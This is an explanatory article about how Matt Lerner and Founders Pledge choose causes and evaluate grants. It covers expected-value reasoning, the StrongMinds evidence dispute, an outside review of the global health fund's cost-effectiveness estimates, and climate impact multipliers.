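# Matt Lerner and how Founders Pledge chooses causes and grants

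## Founders Pledge and the method Lerner set out after 2021

Founders Pledge is a nonprofit that asks entrepreneurs, mostly founders of technology startups, to commit part of the proceeds from their companies to charity, and then helps them decide where to give the money. It launched in 2015 out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs. According to its *Our story* page, by April 2025 its more than 2,050 members in over 45 countries had pledged more than $11.5 billion and donated over $1.5 billion. Members pay no fees, and outside donors, foundations and some members cover the running costs.

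Founders Pledge directs money through advised grants, which members make on its recommendation, and managed funds, which are pools of donations that its staff allocate. The first two funds, for global health and for climate, opened in 2020. In a forum comment, Lerner explained, speaking for himself, that most of the money moves through advice to members, that many of these grants are not public, and that members also give to many organizations the researchers never recommended. Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary*, with data as of March 2026, puts all the money that members have moved to charity at over $1.7 billion, and gifts to recommended opportunities, including those from the wider public, at about $493 million, which is less than a third of that total. Founders Pledge's *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of* gives over $2 billion for the larger figure, which would make the share smaller.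 The share was higher in 2025, when Founders Pledge counts $193 million to its recommendations out of $359 million.

Matt Lerner has run the research team since July 2021. He trained as a quantitative social scientist and worked as a data scientist and journalist at the World Bank and the Economist, according to Founders Pledge's profile *Matt Lerner*, where his title is Managing Director, Research. His graduate thesis was on the effects of giving people cash. In 2026 Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* also lists him as lead of its program on nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He has not always led that program. Founders Pledge announced in *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott* that it had hired Prescott, a molecular biologist and former US diplomat, for the role. Lerner also writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can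 with their money and careers. He notes on his profile there that his posts are his own opinions unless he says otherwise.

### How the team picks what to study

Lerner (2023) set out the team's method in *How we think about charity evaluation*, an essay that Founders Pledge published under his name on 4 May 2023 and has since revised. Much of the method predates his tenure. Founders Pledge had already advised donors, in an earlier unsigned page called *Our approach to charity*, to choose the problem first, then the solution, then the charity. Lerner kept that order and added a good deal about how to reason when the evidence is thin.

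In the process Lerner first described, every researcher began by nominating a handful of topics twice a year, with educated guesses about how important each one was, whether anyone could do something about it, and whether philanthropic money would help. The team discussed, rated and ranked the topics together. Besides the scores, the researchers considered whether they were the best people to study a given topic. They also kept part of the research budget for projects that individuals chose themselves, since Lerner thinks researchers do some of their best work "when they’re out on a limb". The revised *How we think about charity evaluation* keeps the questions and the free research time but leaves out the twice-yearly meeting and the group ranking.

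Founders Pledge reviews the literature on each topic that gets through, which takes from two days to two months, and talks to experts. It then applies three tests. The first is importance, meaning how many lives the problem affects, how badly and for how long. The second is tractability, which requires a plausible, evidence-backed way to make progress, though there need not yet be an organization ready to take the money. The third is whether a philanthropist could make a difference.

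That last test is mostly about neglectedness, meaning how little funding a problem receives relative to its size. In the 2016 figures cited in *Our approach to charity*, mental illness caused twice the disease burden of HIV but received one-fiftieth as much development assistance, a hundredfold gap per unit of burden. If funders pick the cheapest gains first, the next dollar should do more good on the more neglected problem. This inference can fail because a problem may be neglected when nobody has found anything that works, so tractability has to be a separate test. Lerner's version of the third test is also looser than neglectedness alone, since a well-funded cause such as climate can pass if the existing money is going to the wrong places. Founders Pledge's current unsigned summary, *Our methodology*, now lists the tests as scale, tractability and neglectedness, and omits that exception.

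This method rests on a commitment to cause neutrality. Researchers are supposed to favor no topic, country, intervention or group of beneficiaries, except where the choice affects how much suffering a grant would relieve. Future suffering counts the same as present suffering, and animals count too. Neutrality constrains donors much less, since members choose their own causes, and *Our approach to charity* allowed for research at their request, including on problems that affect comparatively few people.

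### What a grant changes

After choosing a cause, the team has to judge charities. Lerner's basic unit for this is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if someone makes the grant and what happens if nobody does. In a randomized trial, the control group stands in for the world without the grant. Lerner is so confident in the Against Malaria Foundation because of trials of the insecticide-treated bednets it distributes. Most other grants have no control group, so the researchers have to estimate what would have happened anyway.

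They also have to estimate the marginal value of a charity's work, the good done by the next dollar, because that is what a donor who gives today buys. It can differ a lot from the average. The Against Malaria Foundation has low fixed costs and a vast number of people still to reach, so Lerner expects new donations to do about as much good per dollar as past ones. Other charities do their best projects first and get less from each further gift. Occasionally the next dollar does more good than the average one. Lerner's example is the Clean Air Task Force, a climate policy group that used money from Founders Pledge's climate fund to expand into new regions. The next dollar can also do no good, if the charity already has more than it can spend. Lerner thinks donors underrate how common this is, so his team tends not to recommend charities that are unusually good at fundraising. This filter is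 crude, as he more or less admits, because a famous charity can still have room for more money.

### Two charities, and a mistake in the sum

Lerner ranks grants with uncertain outcomes by expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. He illustrates this with two imaginary charities, each asking for $1,000. Charity A has a 50% chance of saving two lives, a 40% chance of saving five and a 10% chance of saving none. Charity B has a 30% chance of saving ten, a 20% chance of saving five and a 50% chance of saving none.

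Charity A: (0.5 × 2) + (0.4 × 5) + (0.1 × 0) = 3 lives

Charity B: (0.3 × 10) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.5 × 0) = 4 lives

The essay originally gave B's total as 6 and called B the better choice "by a factor of two". That text was still online during the 2024 giving season. Founders Pledge has since corrected the total to 4, which is still a third higher than A's, and deleted the phrase.

The smaller margin matters because researchers next discount their estimates. They reduce an estimate when the evidence is weak, when political trouble could derail the work, when they have doubts about the organization, or when they suspect their own analysis may be wrong. In Lerner's example, a charity appears to save two lives per $1,000, but the team is only 50% confident in that conclusion, so it counts one life. This calculation assumes that if the team is wrong, the charity saves no one. If it is more likely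 that the charity saves one life instead of two, halving the estimate is too harsh. At 6 lives, Charity B could have lost almost half its value and stayed ahead of an undiscounted Charity A, but at 4 lives, a 25% discount eliminates its lead.

Another worry is that B has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Lerner answers that Founders Pledge evaluates many charities, so the total is what matters. The numbers support him quite strongly. In a single trial, A does better 45% of the time and B does better 42% of the time, with ties making up the rest. Over a hundred independent grants of each kind, B's total is higher about 98% of the time.

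His stated reason is weaker than that. He says the expected value of all the choices together equals the sum of their separate expected values, which is equally true of a single bet, or of a hundred bets that all fail together. A funder is protected by making many grants that succeed or fail fairly independently, with no single rare success supplying most of the expected good. A risk-neutral funder, who ranks by expected value alone with no penalty for a high chance of failure, will take B with or without that protection. Lerner had defended risk neutrality some months before the essay came out, when critics attacked the recommendation of StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression.

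### How unequal charities are

All this effort is worthwhile only if good charities are much better than ordinary ones. Lerner believes that the best may be "ten, a hundred, or even a thousand times more effective than the average". To show why such gaps could be common, he imagines 1,000 charities. Each is equally likely to save any number of lives from 1 to 100 and to cost any amount from $1,000 to $100,000, and the two numbers are unrelated. He then compares the charities by how many lives they save per $1,000.

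Charities in this imaginary world save an average of 2.35 lives per $1,000. Because cost and lives saved are unrelated, this average is the mean number of lives saved, 50.5, multiplied by the mean of one divided by the cost in thousands of dollars, which is ln(100)/99, or about 0.0465. The best possible charity saves 100 lives for $1,000, about 43 times the average. Lerner puts the top 0.1% of charities at 100 times the average, which is impossible here.

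| Charity's rank | Lives saved per $1,000 | Multiple of the average | Lerner's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 0.4 | none given |
| 95th percentile | 8.5 | 3.6 | about 3 |
| 99th percentile | 27 | 12 | 40 |
| 99.9th percentile | 64 | 27 | about 100 |
| Best possible | 100 | 43 | none given |

He may have meant the median, the comparison Founders Pledge makes in a report on groups that raise money for other charities. Even against the median, the figure of 100 times applies only to the single best case. Both versions of the essay still include these figures.

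The skew is still real, because dividing by cost gives very high scores to charities that are both cheap and effective. About four in five charities end up below the average. A donor who could find a charity at the 99.9th percentile would save 27 times as many lives as one who picked at random, which is ample reason to employ researchers.

Lerner's evidence that actual charities look like this is more modest than his headline. In the Disease Control Priorities project, which compared the costs of health programs in developing countries, he finds the most cost-effective programs more than 20 times as good as the least. *Our approach to charity* gives a larger figure for education, where the best program that worked raised test scores 1,000 times as much per dollar as the worst one that worked. Some of that gap is noise, though, and the true difference a donor could have predicted beforehand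 is smaller. Similarly, the charity at the top of any list of estimates is likely to be good, but its estimate is also likely to be too high by chance.

### Small chances of changing a law

Founders Pledge also recommends groups that try to change government policy, and the value of these grants can depend entirely on one small probability. Lerner asks whether such a group's chance of success is 1% or 0.001%. Most people would think of both as "very unlikely", but the difference changes a grant's estimated cost-effectiveness a thousandfold. Suppose a law would save a million lives and the campaign for it costs $1 million. A 1% chance of success means the campaign saves 10,000 lives in expectation, at $100 each, while a 0.001% chance means it saves ten, at $100,000 each. Strictly, the calculation should use how much the grant changes the law's chance of passing, so a campaign for a bill that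 would have passed anyway deserves little credit.

Lerner's remedy is forecasting. His researchers attach probabilities to their predictions, such as how much a charity will raise next year, and later check whether things they called 40% likely happened about 40% of the time. This works well for middling probabilities but badly for tiny ones. A team would have to watch roughly 300 campaigns fail in a row before it could say with 95% confidence that the chance of success was below 1%, and hundreds of thousands to show it was below 0.001%. Making many grants also gives less protection when the chances are tiny. A hundred independent grants with a 1% chance of success each have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, but if each has a 0.001% chance, that falls to 0.1%.

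Lerner had met this problem before he joined Founders Pledge. On 30 July 2020 he published *Informational Lobbying: Theory and Effectiveness*, a review of research on whether giving the US Congress information and arguments can change what it does. His answer was "a very heavily qualified yes". He was 85% confident that such lobbying can shift policy, 70% confident that a dollar spent opposing a proposal does more than a dollar spent supporting one, and 65% confident that lobbying works better on issues the public isn't watching. He also warned that he had found almost no published studies with null results, a sign that failures may go unreported, and he advised against taking any numerical estimate from the literature. More recent scholarship supports the qualified yes. In *How Lobbying Matters*, Garlick, Junk and Brown conclude that better data and methods have, within the last decade,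 let researchers document effects that earlier work had failed to find.

He then built a rough cost-effectiveness analysis, an estimate of the good done per dollar. In his model, lobbying for a policy costs between $20,000 and $10 million, raises the policy's chances by 0 to 5 percentage points, and, if it succeeds, yields between one and 100 million years of healthy life. The model also assumes a one-in-ten chance that the policy does harm. The middle estimate was $879 per healthy year, but the range ran from making things worse to paying $28 million per healthy year.

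The model also shows how much an estimate can depend on very unlikely outcomes. Lerner gave the benefits a lognormal distribution, which has a very long upper tail. His range implies a mean of roughly 620 million healthy years, six times the top of the range. Dividing the expected cost by the expected benefit gives a cost of about 13 cents per healthy year. A funder who ranks strictly by expected value would use that figure, and so would rely almost entirely on the shape of a tail that Lerner had chosen for convenience.

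The midpoint of Lerner's 0-to-5 range, 2.5 points, was no better supported. Stephen Clare, who then worked at Founders Pledge, suggested in reply that policies might fall into two groups, some nearly hopeless and some quite winnable for a known sum, which a bell curve around 2.5 would miss. Three years later, an employee of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, cited 2.5 as the essay's estimate of what lobbying achieves. This was in the comments on *CE: Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas*, a forum post about which new charities to found. Lerner, by then two years into running research at Founders Pledge, replied on 3 July 2023 that the number was meant to be illustrative and conservative, and was "based on nothing more than a rough sense of effect magnitude" from the studies he had read. He added that Clare had probably been right about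 the curve.

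## Global health: how much certainty a grant needs, 2022 to 2025

StrongMinds is a charity that treats depression in Uganda and Zambia, mostly among women. Community members with a few weeks of training lead small groups through interpersonal therapy, which addresses the conflicts and isolation that can contribute to depression. Founders Pledge recommended StrongMinds in a 2019 report. Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that advises donors and runs a donation platform, relied on that recommendation when it labeled the charity "top-rated". At the end of 2022, an Effective Altruism Forum user named Simon argued in *StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet* that the evidence was too weak to justify either the recommendation or the label.

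### Thirteen points or four and a half

StrongMinds reported that its clients' scores fell by 13 points on a standard depression questionnaire. But when the charity compared clients with untreated people, therapy accounted for a fall of only 4.5 points. Simon suggested that untreated people might improve so much because people may join a study when they feel worst and then recover, and because some may exaggerate their symptoms at the start, expecting the charity to hand out cash or goods. The scores after treatment were doubtful too. StrongMinds had found 97% and 99% of patients free of depression in its first two trials, then cut its estimate to about 85% because the staff who led the therapy had also asked the questions.

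Founders Pledge had used the 4.5 points in its model, but Simon thought the model was still too generous by about a factor of two. It treated every point on the questionnaire as equally valuable, although going from severe to mild depression relieves far more suffering than going from mild depression to none. He also complained that StrongMinds had promised regular follow-up studies but had published none after those early trials.

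Lerner answered in the comments as Founders Pledge's research director. He agreed that StrongMinds needed more data before anyone could trust it as much as the top charities of GiveWell, an evaluator with unusually strict standards of evidence. Founders Pledge didn't require that much confidence, he said, because it was risk-neutral. Founders Pledge would recommend a charity to members if the charity did at least as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. A newer evaluation estimated that StrongMinds did about six times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly. Lerner thought GiveWell's top charities did about twice as much good per dollar as StrongMinds, and he recommended them to donors who wanted high confidence.

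Founders Pledge had not published the newer evaluation, so Simon couldn't check it. Lerner conceded that the complaint was fair. He later shared the cost-effectiveness analysis, but not the internal write-up, which quoted private conversations.

To compare therapy with cash, Founders Pledge needs moral weights, which are exchange rates between different kinds of benefit. *Our approach to moral weights* compares lives saved, years of healthy life, years of doubled income and WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point rise in a person's life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, for one year. The team converts income into WELLBYs using cash-transfer data from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that rates charities by how much happier they make people. It values a life relative to income by averaging estimates from three sources: the figures other funders use, the preferences of people in extreme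 poverty, and a calculation of how much happiness a saved life contains. Lerner has noted that the results resemble other evaluators' weights partly because Founders Pledge borrowed from them.

Lerner valued one WELLBY at about $160. If that means $160 of cash given to poor households, a charity rated 5 to 6 produces a WELLBY for around $30.

### What risk neutrality can't excuse

In a longer comment, Lerner put StrongMinds' undiscounted rating at 5 to 6 multiples. He was satisfied that the charity hadn't made up its effects, since a 2002 randomized trial in Uganda supported this kind of therapy and StrongMinds had agreed to a new trial. But he thought bias had very likely inflated them. He calculated that if bias accounted for 80% of the effect, the rating would be 1.2 and StrongMinds would narrowly pass. That result assumes an undiscounted rating of 6. With a rating of 5, the same bias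 would leave exactly 1, with no room for any other error.

Risk neutrality only partly answers Simon, whose main complaint was that the data were still too unclear. Even a risk-neutral funder needs an accurate estimate of the average effect, and some of the problems Simon listed, such as people exaggerating their symptoms at the start, would inflate that estimate. Lerner had first written that Founders Pledge generally discounted for patients' wish to please and similar problems. In the longer comment he acknowledged that the StrongMinds analysis included no such discounts. He had left them out because he thought the Happier Lives Institute, whose estimates he was using, had already accounted for most of the uncertainty.

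In the last evaluation he had given an 80% chance that the next one would put StrongMinds between 5.5 and 7 multiples, but he now lowered this to about 40%. He gave a 70–80% chance that Founders Pledge would still recommend the charity. In a later comment he reported that discounts had brought the rating down to between 1 and 2, which he said was consistent with GiveWell's analysis.

GiveWell had published that analysis in March 2023, with a best guess of 2.3 multiples and a range from 0.4 to 7.5. It started from the same initial effect on patients as the Happier Lives Institute, but multiplied it by 0.8 for patients' wish to please, 0.85 for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and 0.75 for weaker results outside trials. Together these adjustments roughly halve the effect. A slightly larger difference came from the estimated benefit to patients' families. The Happier Lives Institute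 had assumed that each other member of the household gets 53% of the patient's benefit, while GiveWell assumed 15%. One of the three studies behind the 53% turned out to show parents getting worse, and the Institute accepted that correcting this would reduce the figure to 38%.

| Evaluator | Date | StrongMinds' rating in GiveDirectly multiples |
|---|---|---|
| Happier Lives Institute | 2021 | 12 |
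| Founders Pledge, before discounts | Around the start of 2023 | 5 to 6 |
| GiveWell | March 2023 | 2.3 |
| Founders Pledge, after discounts | After March 2023 | 1 to 2 |
| Happier Lives Institute | November 2023 | 3.7 |
| Happier Lives Institute | November 2024 | 5.3 |

### The trial everyone was waiting for

Both sides had pointed to a forthcoming randomized trial, and Lerner was 65–70% confident that it would show a detectable effect. In July 2024, *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda* (Baird, Ozler and colleagues, 2024) reported that the trial had produced a benefit that didn't last.

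The researchers recruited 1,919 girls aged 13 to 19 who were at risk of depression from the areas around 106 community clubs in and near Kampala. They randomly assigned each club to therapy, to therapy followed by a $69 cash gift, or to neither. According to the research network J-PAL's summary, *The Impact of Group-based Therapy and Cash Transfers*, 18.4% of the untreated girls had little or no depression after a year, and therapy raised this by 5.4 percentage points. By spring 2022, more than two years after the therapy, the difference had disappeared. Girls who also received the cash were 10 percentage points less likely to be free of depression after a year than girls who had only the therapy, possibly because the cash arrived just as Covid-19 did and many had to spend it on their families' needs. Therapy cost about $916 for each case of depression averted, which J-PAL says is more than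 people typically consider cost-effective.

Lerner's forecast was therefore correct after one year but not after two. He hadn't given a date, so it can't be clearly scored as right or wrong.

StrongMinds' supporters have reasons to discount the trial. Baird and colleagues point out that the charity had never used youth mentors, treated out-of-school girls or worked through a partner organization. The pandemic may also have reduced the benefits. Happier Lives Institute staff add that 44% of the girls offered therapy never attended a session. If those girls gained nothing, the effect on those who attended was closer to 10 points than 5. That is still small compared with the 85% recovery rate that StrongMinds had thought realistic for its early programs.

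The Happier Lives Institute gives the trial 20% of the weight in its estimate, and it raised its rating to 5.3 multiples in a November 2024 update to its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023). One of its reasons for the low weight is that StrongMinds was working through a new partner. That objection is weaker now, because by its own count StrongMinds delivers 78% of its therapy through partners. Most of these are government health workers and teachers, who may well do better than young club mentors. StrongMinds has been raising money for another trial.

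### Three grants under inspection

Founders Pledge set a much higher bar for its Global Health and Development Fund than for recommendations to members. The fund's grants were supposed to be at least 10 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, roughly the level of GiveWell's marginal grants. In 2024 Giving What We Can examined whether they met that bar.

Giving What We Can's researchers spent about ten working days on each evaluator they reviewed in 2024, including planning and correspondence, according to *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators*. They asked for documents, identified the questions most likely to affect their conclusions, and sought comments from the evaluator and outside experts. They checked three Founders Pledge grants in detail, choosing fairly large ones because they expected the fund to have worked more carefully on those.

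They found a serious problem in each. In the first grant, someone had typed an extra zero into one of the inputs, which raised Founders Pledge's rating from 12 multiples to 42. In the second, the researcher had applied a treatment's effect on older children to the death rate for all children, though most child deaths occur in the first months of life. This overstated the benefit by about 50%, and the corrected rating fell below 10. The third grant depended on a 35% chance that a new technology would spread widely, with little evidence for that figure. Six months later Founders Pledge used 25% for the same technology without explaining the change, and that figure would also put the original grant's rating below 10.

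Giving What We Can's second worry was that the senior researcher who ran the fund had just left, and there was too little internal review to assure donors that the quality would hold up. It decided not to recommend the fund, but kept it on its donation platform and said the grants might still be as good as GiveWell's. It also liked the strategy of backing young organizations and credited Founders Pledge with funding several of them before GiveWell did.

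### Is checking worth the time?

Lerner called the evaluation very thorough and said it would help his team improve, but he objected that only GiveWell could pass it. He thought the evaluation implied three ideas that Founders Pledge rejected: that a funder must spend a lot of time on a precise estimate before it can call a grant cost-effective, that it should decide whether to make the grant based on that estimate alone, and that maximizing calculated expected value grant by grant is the best way to run a whole program.

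His main argument was that studying each grant as closely as GiveWell would takes time researchers could spend finding others. The fund often made urgent grants of $50,000 to $200,000 to small organizations, some of which later won GiveWell's support. With closer study, the team would find fewer of these grants, and some promising charities might close or grow too slowly in the meantime. He argued that a risk-neutral funder should accept some mistakes in return for more good grants. Founders Pledge has guidelines for how long to spend on a grant, based on what else the researcher could be doing.

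Giving What We Can's researchers replied that they also rejected the three ideas. They accepted rough estimates as long as the assumptions were conservative, and they had checked three grants because one bad result could have been a fluke. Lerner described the estimates as only one indication among several, but the fund only made grants that scored above 10, and the researchers knew of no grant above 10 that it would have ruled out.

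They have the stronger argument here, largely because of what Lerner himself wrote. In the same discussion, he said that a good estimate uses conservative inputs and shows that a grant clears the bar, without trying to be precise. Two of the three estimates failed that test. His argument about time is a good reason to skip a month of reading on a $100,000 grant, but not to skip an hour with a colleague who might notice an extra zero. On a grant that size, the difference between 12 multiples and 9 does as much good as giving poor households $300,000 in cash.

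Errors also do more damage than they seem to, because a funder picks the grants with the highest estimates. A commenter imagined 100 possible grants, each truly worth about 10 multiples, and a hurried evaluator whose estimates are typically off by 3. If the evaluator funds the top 16, their average estimate will be about 14.6, and all of the extra 4.6 is luck. Lerner accepted the point but replied that it matters less when grants differ a lot in their true value. He is right about the mathematics, but nobody has shown how much the true values of the fund's grants vary compared with the errors in its estimates. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, luck accounts for half of a grant's apparent lead over the average if the two vary equally, and a fifth if true values vary twice as much as the errors.

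### Counting the failures

Lerner also asked donors to look at what happened to past grantees, several of which GiveWell or other funders later judged cost-effective. The fund's former manager, who had moved to GiveWell and was speaking personally, made the same case. She accepted that most of the errors were hers, said she had never taken the exact numbers seriously, and listed the roughly 20 grants since January 2023 that she could recall. Many were too recent to judge, but she didn't yet consider any a miss.

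A list of successes isn't enough to calculate an average. If five equal grants each achieved 30 multiples and the rest achieved nothing, the fund would have averaged 15 multiples over ten grants, which beats its bar, but only 7.5 over twenty, which falls short. It is also a little odd for a fund that says it takes risks to have no misses. If ten of the grants were old enough to judge and each had a 30% chance of failing, the chance of all ten succeeding would be less than 3%. Perhaps the grants were safer than they sounded, or perhaps nobody had decided in advance what would count as failure.

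Later support from GiveWell is decent evidence that the fund can spot good charities early. But Giving What We Can noted in its discussion with the former manager that several of these successes came from a single charity incubator, and that the supply of such charities is limited. It wanted to know what additional donations would achieve under a new manager, and past successes are weaker evidence of that. The former manager had mostly been thinking of donors who would never have given to GiveWell, for whom the comparison with GiveWell matters less.

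### A new fund with larger grants

Founders Pledge has since turned the fund into the Catalytic Impact Fund, which looks for grants that change whole systems, remove bottlenecks or attract other money. The change came after US foreign aid collapsed in early 2025. Founders Pledge and the charity The Life You Can Save first responded by raising more than $13 million to keep threatened health programs running. Founders Pledge estimates that this saved 4,718 lives, or about one for every $2,800.

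The team is mostly new. Katrina Sill leads it, and Caitlin McGugan, previously a senior researcher at GiveWell for six years, joined in May 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Health & Development Program*. These changes partly address the staffing concern. Collinson (2025) interviewed Sill in *Philanthropy's Evolving Role in Global Development with Katrina Sill* for the Center for Global Development, a think tank that Founders Pledge helps fund. Sill described the fund as risk-neutral and said it now aims for 15 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers. Its researchers attach forecasts to every evaluation and later check them. If Founders Pledge publishes the results, they could provide the missing count of failures.

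Sill also told Collinson that grants had averaged $100,000 to $300,000 and that she hoped to make some of $1 million to $3 million. Lerner's argument about time gets weaker as grants grow, because a mistake on a $2 million grant costs twenty times as much as the same mistake on a $100,000 one. No outside reviewer has yet tested whether the checking has improved. Giving What We Can's next round of reviews, *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, covered only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute.

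### Better giving and the best giving

In September 2026, the new fund made a $470,318 grant for efforts to persuade governments and global health funds to send more of their aid to the poorest countries. The grant's value depends on leverage, the amount of other people's money that each donated dollar redirects. In a forum comment written in a personal capacity, Lerner worked through how valuable leverage can be even when the redirected money goes to mediocre uses.

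Lerner imagined donors spending $1 billion on work that saves one life per $1 million, or 1,000 lives in total. If someone persuaded them to switch to work that saves a life for $100,000, the same money would save 10,000 lives, a gain of 9,000. Lerner assumed that GiveWell's top charities save a life for about $5,000, far less than either kind of work. Saving 9,000 lives at that rate would cost $45 million, so it's worth spending up to $45 million on persuading the donors. Each dollar spent on persuasion therefore has to move at least about $22. This holds only if the campaign works and the donors wouldn't have switched anyway. If the campaign has only a one-in-ten chance of working, it's worth at most $4.5 million.

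Lerner thinks such chances are hard to find, and suggests looking in governments and large foundations, where one person can influence a great deal of money. He doesn't want Founders Pledge to apply the same idea to its own members by helping them find, say, a better arts or American education charity. He wrote that the organization has discussed this many times and concluded that focusing on "better" giving would be a kind of "value drift" that would reduce its impact over the medium and long term.

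Suppose a member is about to give $100,000 to work that saves one life per $1 million. By Lerner's own numbers, moving the gift to work that saves one life per $100,000 would save 0.9 more lives, while moving it to a top charity would save 19.9 more. Founders Pledge would have to be about 22 times as successful at persuading members to make the smaller improvement to do as much good. It might be, with members who will never leave their favorite cause. Members also give to many charities regardless of Founders Pledge's advice, so there is some giving of this kind to improve. But Lerner worries about what happens to an organization that gets used to asking donors for smaller improvements.

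## Comparing causes and rating grants that are hard to measure, 2022 to 2024

Lerner won't settle for "better" giving within a member's favorite cause, but he accepts that donors will move only so far. Founders Pledge has historically sorted its recommendations into three worldviews: current generations, the long-term future and animal welfare. In a 2023 forum comment, speaking for himself, Lerner wrote that members move much more easily between causes within a worldview than across worldviews. Someone who funds work on rare diseases may well switch to malaria, but it is harder to get that person to care much more about chickens.

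Lerner said his team spent a lot of time ranking causes within each worldview and ended up "avoiding the question of how to prioritize across worldviews". Founders Pledge had no dedicated animal welfare researcher and had historically taken its recommendations in that area from partner organizations. For *Animal Welfare*, for example, Founders Pledge's researchers drew their two candidates from the work of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and Animal Charity Evaluators. They finished investigating only one, The Humane League, because the other couldn't share its documents in time.

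Lerner said Founders Pledge had no researcher working on animals because members had donated less to animals than to the other worldviews. But he wasn't sure which caused which, since members may give less to a field that nobody there is studying.

### Whose values decide

Lerner's 2023 essay commits researchers to cause neutrality and takes animals into account. But the advisers who talk to members first ask about a member's values, then choose matching charities from the research team's list, according to Founders Pledge's unsigned *Our value discovery approach*. They are unlikely to recommend an animal charity to a member who gives animals a low priority.

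The two policies are partly compatible. Members choose a worldview based on their values, and the researchers look for the best option within it without favoring any cause. But a member who cares most about animals gets a list that no specialist at Founders Pledge has researched, so Founders Pledge isn't neutral even among its members' values.

Lerner's practical argument also doesn't estimate how much good persuading members would do, which determines whether a hard persuasion job is worth attempting. Around 2020, Stephen Clare and Aidan Goth had built a rough model for Founders Pledge in which The Humane League did 852 times as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation. If the malaria charity is itself ten times as good as whatever a member would otherwise fund, persuading the member to fund The Humane League gains about 950 times as much as persuading them to fund malaria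 nets. It would therefore be worth trying even if members agreed only one-hundredth as often. The figure depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts. Giving chickens a thousandth of the weight they have in the model would put the nets slightly ahead. Lerner may be right that members won't change their minds, but without the ranking his team avoided, he can't know that trying to persuade them is a poor use of time.

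Lerner has described climate as a separate specialty alongside the three worldviews. In a May 2023 update on its climate work, Founders Pledge took a donor's concern for climate as given and asked only which climate grants do the most good. Vasco Grilo, a forum writer who compares causes, instead compared the climate fund with giving to other causes. In *Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund might be more cost-effective* (2024), he estimated that the fund did about 3.3 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's Top Charities Fund, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 30 times, and about 1/460 as much as campaigns for chicken welfare.

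Grilo accepted that the fund could still make sense for people who would otherwise give to worse climate charities. Johannes Ackva, who manages the fund, has confirmed that most of its donors aren't cause-neutral. But Grilo thought that advisers who call themselves cause-neutral should try hard to influence which areas their donors support, because that may matter more than anything else they do.

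### Gaps in a crowded field

Climate work is well funded, but the team thinks the money is badly allocated, so they look for neglected technologies, regions and strategies within the field.

Crowding makes a grant's effect harder to work out. The team has to judge whether someone else would have paid, whether another group would have done the same work, and whether other policies would have cut the same emissions anyway. In the May 2023 update, Founders Pledge estimated that studying how well an intervention works is less than half the work of estimating a grant's effect. If a grant has an independent 50% chance of making a difference in each of those three respects, its expected effect is only an eighth of the emissions it appears to cut.

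A 2022 grant shows what the team looks for. Founders Pledge gave $1.6 million to Qvist Consulting to study how five Asian countries could "repower" coal plants, replacing the coal with heat from advanced nuclear reactors or deep geothermal wells. Months later, a forum user asked in *On what basis did Founder's Pledge disperse USD1.6 mil* why so much had gone to a firm whose website was an empty template. Ackva replied that the money covered two years of work at around $150,000 per country per year, and that Staffan Qvist was a leading expert on the idea. He also thought nobody else would fund it, partly because environmentalists have long opposed nuclear power. Donors had waited about nine months for this explanation, and Ackva apologized for not having published the analysis. The questioner found his answer very reassuring.

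### How multipliers combine

An impact multiplier is a feature that makes some grants in a field more effective than others. Working on a neglected technology is one, and trying to change government policy instead of cutting emissions directly is another. Founders Pledge thinks the best grants have several at once, and that the effects multiply. If three features each triple a grant's value, together they make it 27 times as good, rather than the nine times you would get by adding them.

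Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the method on two imaginary organizations. Organization A campaigns in Europe for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Organization B supports superhot-rock geothermal energy in the United States. The researchers gave each organization a range of values for each of seven multipliers and ran simulations that drew a value from each range.

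| Multiplier | A: carbon removal, Europe | B: geothermal, US |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy instead of direct work | 5 to 20 | 5 to 20 |
| Speeding up innovation | Same as B | Same as A |
| Choice of technology | Usually worse | Better in over 90% of simulations |
| Region's capacity to innovate | Similar | Similar, less certain |
| Usefulness if climate efforts go badly | 20th to 40th percentile | 60th to 80th percentile |
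| Strength of the organization | Similar | Similar |
| Chance that nobody else would pay | Slightly lower | Slightly higher, less certain |

Multiplying everything together gave A an average score of 3.7 and B an average of 123. Ackva and colleagues called this a difference of about 40 times, though it is closer to 33. B scored higher in 91% of the simulations.

The comparison can be much more certain than either score because many of the same unknowns affect both organizations. Nobody knows whether advocacy multiplies a donation's effect by 5 or by 20, but either figure would change A and B in proportion and leave the ratio between them the same. The ratio depends on the few ways the organizations differ, and here nearly all of the gap comes from the technology and how useful it would be in a bad future. The researchers assigned those percentiles by judgment and described this part of the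 model as preliminary. A funder who disagreed with them about geothermal energy would get a quite different answer from the same method.

Grilo raised a mathematical objection in the comments. To show how little anyone can know about a climate grant's absolute effect, Ackva and colleagues had imagined four uncertain steps between the grant and lower emissions. One was uncertain by a factor of 3 and the others by a factor of 10 each. They multiplied these to get an overall uncertainty of 3,000. Grilo pointed out that independent errors partly cancel, because it would be unusual for all four to go wrong in the same direction. With bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, the overall factor is about 63:

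e^√((ln 3)² + 3 × (ln 10)²) ≈ 63

Ackva conceded that 3,000 was wrong as an estimate of the uncertainty and said he had meant it as a quick illustration. He added that real grants involve seven or more uncertain steps. If seven independent steps are each uncertain by a factor of 10, Grilo's formula gives a combined uncertainty of about a factor of 440. That is still too wide to tell whether a grant clears a fixed bar, so the case for comparing grants with each other still holds.

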